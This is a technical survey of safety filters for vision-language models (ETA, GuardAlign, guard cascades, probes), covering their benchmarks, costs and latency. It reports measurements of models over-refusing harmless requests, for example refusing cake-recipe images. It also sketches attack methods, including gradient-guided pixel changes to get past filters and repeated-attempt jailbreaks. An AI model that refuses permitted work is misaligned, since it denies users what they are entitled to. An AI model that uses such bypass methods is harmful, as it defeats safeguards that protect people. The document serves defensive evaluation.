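With Self-Examination, the VLM judges its own answer, while AdaShield-Adapt and DPP add safety text to the prompt. DPP worked best in dangerous scenes, but it also led the VLM to refuse more than a third of the harmless MOSSBench requests.

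Average accuracy can hide a trade-off between safety and usefulness. With the older LLaVA-1.6-7B, DPP raised accuracy in dangerous scenes from 2.50% to 32.27% and lowered it in safe scenes from 99.50% to 71.07%. The average barely changed, from 51.00% to 51.67%. A VLM that refused everything would also average about 50%, so operators should check accuracy in dangerous and safe scenes separately.

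Zhang and colleagues could largely predict the labels in some benchmarks, including MSSBench, from the pictures alone. They recommend checking that the label still depends on the picture once the question is known, and on the question once the picture is known. For the second condition, they measure how uncertain the label is for each picture. The result is 0 bits if each picture's label never changes and 1 bit if each picture is labeled safe as often as unsafe.

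MSSBench scores 0 bits. VLGuard scores 0.716, but simple colour statistics still separate its safe and unsafe examples almost perfectly, so a good score is not enough on its own. An operator should also try to predict the labels of new test items from the pictures alone and from the questions alone. If either method predicts them well, the test needs better pairs.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025) pairs the same typed request, "Describe the image.", with pictures that contain either harmful instructions, such as how to make a bomb, or harmless ones, such as how to make a cake. A model that refuses to describe the cake instructions is clearly over-refusing. The benchmark also alters the pictures slightly to test whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

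Some refusals come from the VLM, not the filter. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compares the same text prompts sent alone and with a blank picture. The blank picture made refusals much more common for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects but not for neutral ones. In another test, Li and colleagues paired harmless questions with harmful pictures, and nine of the ten VLMs refused less than 26% of the time. With no picture, refusals stayed below 7%.

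An over-refusal test needs sensitive but harmless requests, and the operator has to run the undefended VLM with the same pictures. Otherwise, the operator could blame the filter for refusals that the VLM would have given anyway. The benchmarks in the ETA and GuardAlign papers include no set of harmless requests chosen to look harmful, and Liu and colleagues' comparison leaves out ETA, ECSO and GuardAlign.

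### Why short answers hide over-refusal

The two papers measure general ability mostly with questions that need a letter, a word or a short phrase. These are the scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Benchmark | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 64.60 | 63.83 | 64.69 | 65.68 |
| ScienceQA, with images | 69.51 | 69.36 | 69.51 | 70.23 |
| TextVQA | 58.20 | 58.15 | 58.15 | 58.95 |
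| VQAv2 | 78.51 | 78.39 | 78.51 | 79.21 |
| MME perception (out of 2,000) | 1505.88 | 1495.88 | 1506.13 | 1508.29 |

ETA hardly changes any score. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many academic subjects, all six VLMs scored the same with ETA as without it. The simplest explanation is that ETA almost never intervened. That is good for users who ask such questions, but these scores don't measure the quality of the answers that ETA does rewrite.

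GuardAlign's scores rose slightly on every benchmark in the table. Zhu and colleagues suggest that masking removes distracting parts of the picture and that the attention adjustment helps the VLM combine the picture with the text. They did not test either explanation separately.

These tests have two weaknesses as evidence about over-refusal. ETA's reward check favours very short answers. The questions are also mostly about everyday photographs, signs and school subjects, which are unlikely to trigger a safety filter. A photograph of a fuse box with a request for a full explanation of the wiring is much more likely to trigger one.

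A better test would collect several hundred ordinary requests that need answers of at least a paragraph. The requests should cover medicine, chemistry, electrical repairs and news photographs, where good answers often mention injuries, poisons or crime. A judge would then compare each final answer with the VLM's draft, both unlabeled, and people would check a sample of the judgments.

Counting ties as successes can also hide a loss of usefulness. On SPA-VL Help, where GPT-4-Turbo compared each defended model's answers with those of the undefended model, ETA scored 96.6% and GuardAlign 93.6% with ties included. A pipeline that never intervened would score 100% on this measure, and one that changed only 2% of answers but made all of them worse would still score 98%. The operator should therefore report how many answers the pipeline changed and what share of those became worse.

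SPA-VL Help doesn't purely test ordinary use either. GPT-4-Turbo is warned that the questions may be harmful, so an answer could win because it is safer or because it is more useful.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer VLMs still give unsafe answers to many of these requests. When He et al. tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a 2025 model, without a guard, 40.78% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded. The ETA paper reported almost the same unsafe rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the two teams used different judges.

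These guards' scores differ widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Higher scores in the table are better. VLSBench contains harmful requests whose typed text doesn't reveal the harm, MM-SafetyBench++ tests helpfulness in context, and XSTest gives safe and unsafe prompts equal weight.

| Guard and position | VLSBench | MM-SafetyBench | MM-SafetyBench++ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
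| No guard | 58.55 | 59.22 | 78.33 | 85.70 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B, before | 99.96 | 73.80 | 21.00 | 89.70 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B, after | 92.37 | 69.36 | 61.52 | 84.75 |
| JudiAct, before | 67.25 | 74.70 | 82.33 | 88.35 |
| JudiAct, after | 72.16 | 70.36 | 82.80 | 84.20 |

GuardReasoner-Omni stopped nearly every unsafe answer on VLSBench when it ran before generation, but the score on MM-SafetyBench++ fell from 78.33 to 21.00. On XSTest, whose prompts contain only text, the score was higher with this guard than with no guard. An operator who tested over-refusal only with XSTest could therefore have chosen a guard that blocks a large share of harmless requests with pictures.

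Zhu and colleagues tested GuardAlign on two larger VLMs, the 38-billion and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5. GPT-4o rated the safety of their responses to MM-SafetyBench from 0 to 10. GuardAlign raised the smaller model's scores by 0.35 to 0.45 points and the larger one's by 0.82 to 0.98. These results suggest that the method still helps on larger models, but an average score doesn't show how many responses were dangerous.

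Zhu and colleagues haven't yet tested GuardAlign on reasoning models, and its results may not hold for them. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a safety prefix's effect has more time to fade. Reasoning models can also be less safe to begin with. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the lowest refusal rate of Li and colleagues' ten VLMs when the harm was only in the picture.

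Operators of reasoning models should score the reasoning and the final answer separately. With a defence like ETA's, it is also worth trying the prefix both before the reasoning and between the reasoning and the answer. By the time the model reaches the second position, it may already have planned a harmful answer.

### Users who adapt to the filter

A fixed set of attacks measures how a pipeline handles people who don't try to get around the filter. Real attackers can change a request after each refusal and keep whatever works.

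Zhu and colleagues designed attacks to get past GuardAlign's detector. On MM-SafetyBench, these attacks raised the unsafe rate of the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B to between 69% and 90%. But they lowered the rate with ETA from 15.83% to between 4.27% and 5.93%, and also lowered the rate with GuardAlign, so they did not seriously test either defence.

A stronger attack would search for a picture that makes the VLM comply and also gets past the filter. With ETA, the attack only has to get past one of the two checks. CLIP, ArmoRM and the VLMs in these tests are all open models, so an attacker can run the whole pipeline and use the models' gradients to find which pixels to change.

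If users can't get the filter's models, the operator can instead test the filter by giving people or an attacking language model a fixed number of attempts per harmful goal. The operator should report the attacker's success rate after one, ten and fifty attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker would succeed 40% of the time within ten attempts and 92% within fifty. A filter with a low unsafe rate on single requests can therefore still fail often against repeated attempts.

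The attackers should start again whenever the operator changes a threshold or a model, because old attacks may stop working and new ones may become possible. The operator should also keep some harmful requests out of all tuning. Otherwise, the pipeline may improve only on the attacks its developers have already found.

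## Estimating cost and latency

A pipeline can pass all these tests and still be too slow or expensive to run. Published timings can differ widely even for the same defence. For example, ETA adds about a tenth of a second per answer in one paper and about 26 seconds in another. Both figures can be right, because the added time depends mainly on how many responses the pipeline rewrites and how long those responses are.

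### The average cost of a request

For a pipeline that checks every draft and rewrites the flagged ones:

average cost = G + C_image + C_response + *f* × R

G is the cost of the VLM's ordinary response, the two C terms are the costs of the checks, *f* is the share of requests that the pipeline flags, and R is the cost of a rewrite. All the terms can be in seconds, GPU-seconds or money. The flag rate depends on the traffic. If *h* is the share of harmful requests:

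*f* = (1 − *h*) × flag rate on harmless requests + *h* × flag rate on harmful requests

ETA's rewrites take a lot of compute because it generates and scores five candidates for each sentence. A ten-sentence response requires generating 50 candidate sentences and calling an 8-billion-parameter reward model 50 times.

### Two sets of timings for ETA

Ding and colleagues measured how many seconds ETA and ECSO took per answer on MMBench and ScienceQA, two sets of harmless questions with very short answers.

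| VLM and test | No defence | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, MMBench | 0.52 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, ScienceQA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

ETA added 0.05 to 0.14 seconds, an increase of 22% to 64% over the undefended model. ETA attributes ECSO's larger increase to unnecessary repairs. Some of it must also come from ECSO's self-evaluation, which requires another call to the VLM even when the draft needs no repair.

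Zhu and colleagues timed ETA and GuardAlign with LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of harmful requests. They report total running times, so the seconds per request below are those totals divided by the number of requests.

| Test | No defence | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL Harm (265 requests) | 37 min (8.4 s) | 2 h 30 min (34.0 s) | 42 min (9.5 s) |
| MM-SafetyBench (1,680 requests) | 5 h 02 min (10.8 s) | 13 h 40 min (29.3 s) | 5 h 28 min (11.7 s) |

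Both teams used RTX A6000 GPUs, so the hardware probably doesn't explain the gap. Answer length explains a lot of it. The undefended VLM took 36 times as long per request on SPA-VL Harm as on MMBench, where it only had to give a letter. The flag rate explains most of the rest. ETA probably rewrote almost nothing on MMBench, so the checks account for most of its extra 0.05 seconds there. Rewriting accounts for most of the extra 25.6 seconds on SPA-VL Harm.

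ETA's safety results give a rough idea of how long one rewrite takes. ETA removed 77 unsafe responses on SPA-VL Harm, so it must have rewritten at least 29% of the drafts. The string-matching results show that it left at least 103 drafts unchanged, so it rewrote at most 61%. An average of 25.6 extra seconds then means 42 to 88 seconds per rewrite, or 5 to 11 times as long as an ordinary response. The same calculation for MM-SafetyBench gives 40 to 75 seconds. (This combines one team's timings with the other's safety results, and assumes that the running times don't include loading the models or judging the responses.)

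The next table uses 8.4 seconds for the response, 0.15 for the two checks and 60 for a rewrite. The 0.15 is a guess based on the short-answer tests, and the reward model may take somewhat longer on a long draft.

| Share of requests flagged | Average time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34% (ETA on TextVQA) | 8.8 s | 4% |
| 1% | 9.2 s | 9% |
| 6% (about the OR gate's rate on TextVQA) | 12.2 s | 45% |
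| 20% | 20.6 s | 145% |
| 42% | 33.8 s | 302% |

With a flag rate of 42%, the estimated time is close to what Zhu and colleagues measured for ETA on SPA-VL Harm. But very few services receive only harmful requests. If 1% of requests are harmful and ETA flags 42% of those and 0.34% of the rest, the overall flag rate is 0.76% and the average time is 9.0 seconds.

That is less than GuardAlign's 9.5 seconds. GuardAlign adds about a second to every request and never rewrites, so ETA is faster on average when it flags fewer than about 1.6% of requests. This break-even point ranges from 1.1% to 2.3%, depending on the estimate of how long a rewrite takes. GuardAlign does better in Zhu and colleagues' comparison partly because every request in it was an attack.

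### The slowest requests

At a flag rate of 0.76%, the average wait rises by only 7%, but about one user in 130 waits 69 seconds. Even the 99th percentile, a common measure of slow responses, would not reflect these delays because they affect less than 1% of traffic. The operator should therefore time flagged requests separately.

Each flagged request uses about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. An attacker could slow the service for everybody by sending many of them, so the pipeline needs to limit simultaneous rewrites and return a fixed refusal to any flagged request over that limit.

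ECSO has a similar problem. *DefenSee* (2025) reports an average of more than 15 seconds per request with ECSO, against about 5.15 without a defence. Each request that ECSO repairs needs four sequential VLM calls. A quick check before generation adds much less time. *Agentic Moderation* (2025) reports about 0.015 seconds for a check that classifies the user's intent and looks up a policy. It times this check, the later review of the response and the generation separately, so its figures are easier to use in the cost formula.

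A fair comparison of latency also needs the number of tokens generated, because a defence can finish sooner by writing less. *SafeRI* (2026) presents a defence for VLMs that decides at each token whether to intervene. The undefended model took 7.525 seconds per request, SafeRI took 8.929, and a version that always intervened took 5.023. The always-on version finished sooner because it tended to give short, safe responses on a test with many harmful requests. SafeRI produced tokens 50.8% faster than the always-on version, so it must have written about 2.7 times as many.

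### Memory

ETA keeps its reward model, ArmoRM, loaded alongside the VLM. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter VLM takes about 14 GB and ArmoRM another 16 GB, so ETA more than doubles the memory needed for weights. Both models fit together on a 48 GB A6000 but not on a 24 GB card.

A smaller guard model could replace ArmoRM for the draft check. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a version of Google's Gemma-3-4B, takes the prompt and, optionally, a response and an image, which ArmoRM can't use. It would need about 8 GB, but it gives safety labels instead of a reward, so ETA would still need something else to rank its candidate sentences. GuardAlign needs no model beyond CLIP.

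A service with several copies of the VLM can share one reward model among them. Scoring a draft takes far less time than writing it, so a reward model that served only one copy would be idle most of the time.

### How long a guard model takes

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares current guard models. NVIDIA, which makes several of them, is a partner in the project, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The benchmark timed each model on the same 450 text prompts, one request at a time. OpenAI's moderation service ran on OpenAI's own servers, while the other models ran on B200-class GPUs, so its latency isn't directly comparable with theirs.

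These measurements are useful for comparing guards that check typed prompts, but less so for planning a VLM pipeline, because the prompts had no pictures and the guards did not check responses. A guard that processes a picture and a page of text will take longer, and users will wait longer still when requests queue for a busy GPU.

Guards that write out their reasoning are much slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents ARBITER, a text guard that writes a case for "safe", a case for "unsafe" and a comparison of the two before it gives a verdict. On one H100 GPU, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard without reasoning. The paper also cites earlier work in which reasoning added 170.7% to a guard's latency, but only 34.9% when the reasoning was limited to one sentence.

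The reasoning guard takes 0.664 seconds, which adds about 8% to an 8.4-second response but nearly quadruples the time for a 0.23-second answer. These comparisons are rough because the GPUs differ. An operator could use the fast guard on every request and the reasoning guard only on the 5% that look most suspicious. The average guard time would be 0.067 + 0.05 × 0.664, or 0.10 seconds per request.

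### Cascades

This arrangement is a cascade, in which a cheap check handles all traffic and sends suspicious cases to an expensive one. Its average cost is:

cost of checking = c₁ + *e* × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests cascades that stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers judge only text, and they process each response together with its prompt. In the first cascade, the first-stage model is about a third the size of the second-stage model and escalates about 10% of traffic. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal, so the researchers set the threshold low enough to flag the vast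 majority of known attacks.

If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the first stage costs 0.33 and escalation adds 0.10. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, matching the share the team reports. Reducing the cost of the first stage would therefore save more than reducing the escalation rate.

The team's next system uses a linear probe on the protected model's own activations as the first stage, which adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the team estimates that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe escalated 5.5% of real traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% overall.

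The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative compute | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
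| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. But the newer second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three on its own, so the cascade contributed a factor of only about 1.8. The probe saves much more. The safety comparison is less certain, because one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate higher than the first system's.

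*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe passes a prompt that scores below a lower threshold, blocks one that scores above an upper threshold, and sends those in between to a language model. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Its error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to the language model. That setting probably costs more than a fiftieth, since running the language model on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. This study also covers only text, and only the user's prompts.

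### When the first stage is confidently wrong

A cascade misses a dangerous request if the first stage gives it a low score, because the second stage never receives it. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* with a text-only cascade that uses word patterns, then a simple classifier on a CPU, then a small model on a GPU. (Two of the team are affiliated with Trustwise, a vendor.) The simple classifier settled 80% of prompts when the attacks resembled its training data. When the attacks came from unfamiliar sources, it confidently let 72% of them through.

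Kramár and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simple linear probe, which missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts. Changing the probe's design fixed most of this weakness, but their cascade still doesn't defend well against attackers who adapt.

Lowering the escalation threshold may not help much with mistakes that the first stage makes with high confidence. The operator can find some of them by also sending a random 1% of passed traffic to the second stage, which adds 0.01 × c₂ to the average cost.

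None of these three studies tested images, and Zhang and colleagues' VLM probes transferred poorly between benchmarks, so a VLM cascade needs its own tests. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, applies the idea to multimodal models. It combines signals from several of the model's layers as the model processes the prompt and writes its response. Alibaba reports better results than other built-in guards on more than 30 benchmarks.

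### Showing the response as the VLM writes it

Most chat services stream their responses, so the user starts reading almost immediately. Checking the whole draft before showing it prevents this. With the timings above, the first word appears after about 8.5 seconds, even though the checks add only 2% to the total time. For most users, this delay will matter more than the rest of the pipeline's cost.

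ETA could avoid most of this overhead without changing any result. When an image passes the image check, the AND gate releases the draft regardless of the reward model's score, so the pipeline can stream the draft and skip the reward model. ETA's image check flagged about 4.44% of TextVQA's questions, so roughly 96% of such requests could stream normally.

The image check can also run while the VLM is writing. ETA writes a draft regardless of the check's result, so this wastes no computation, and the pipeline only has to hold back the first words until the result arrives. If the pipeline instead blocks flagged images immediately, starting early wastes part of a draft for each blocked request. This usually wastes little computation overall when the pipeline blocks few requests.

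A pipeline with an OR gate, or with a guard that checks every response, has to check text as it arrives. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a guard that checks each token without the later ones tends to refuse sensitive but harmless content and to miss jailbreaks. For example, it might refuse a response at "To make the poison", before the sentence ends with "harmless, call a specialist".

Cunningham and colleagues deal with part of this problem in training. Each exchange has a single label, so a harmless opening is labelled harmful if the response turns dangerous later. If the same opening also appears in harmless responses, ordinary training pushes the probe towards giving it a 50% probability of harm. They instead weight each token's error in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the probe's harm score averaged over 16 tokens. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one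 with −3. This weighting gives the harmless opening almost no influence on training and penalizes confident false alarms heavily.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks one sentence at a time, in parallel with a text-only model's generation, and releases only the sentences that pass. If an 8.4-second response has ten sentences, the first is ready after about 0.84 seconds. A guard that takes 0.067 seconds would let the user start reading after 0.9 seconds instead of 8.5. Later checks add no delay as long as each finishes before the VLM completes the next sentence. ARBITER's 0.664 seconds would only just be fast enough.

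Sentences that look harmless separately can together form a dangerous plan, so the guard should check each new sentence together with all the text before it. If it detects the plan at the sixth sentence, it can stop the response, but the user has already read the first five. If a partial answer could do serious harm, the service should hold back the whole response until the guard has checked it.

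ETA never changes a sentence after choosing it, so it could show each sentence of a rewrite immediately, about one every six seconds for a ten-sentence rewrite. But a final check on the complete rewrite would then come too late to withdraw anything.

### Paying for several candidates

A pipeline that generates N complete candidates for every request has to run generation and filtering N times, and then score each candidate that passes the filter with the reward model. Generating five candidates one after another, at 8.4 seconds each, takes 42 seconds. Generating several at once on the same GPU shortens the wait considerably, but the user still has to wait for the longest one to finish. On a busy server, the extra candidates also leave less capacity for other users.

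Stopping at the first candidate that passes the filter costs much less. If each candidate has an independent probability *p* of passing and the limit is N, the average number of draws is:

(1 − (1 − *p*)^N) / *p*

With *p* = 0.68 and a limit of five draws, the pipeline needs about 1.5 draws, or 12 seconds of generation. An ordinary request with *p* = 0.99 needs 1.01 draws, or 8.5 seconds. Always generating five candidates takes 42 seconds in both cases, and a poor ranker can make the result less safe as the number of candidates grows. Generating five candidates for all traffic is therefore hard to justify unless the reward model clearly improves ordinary answers.
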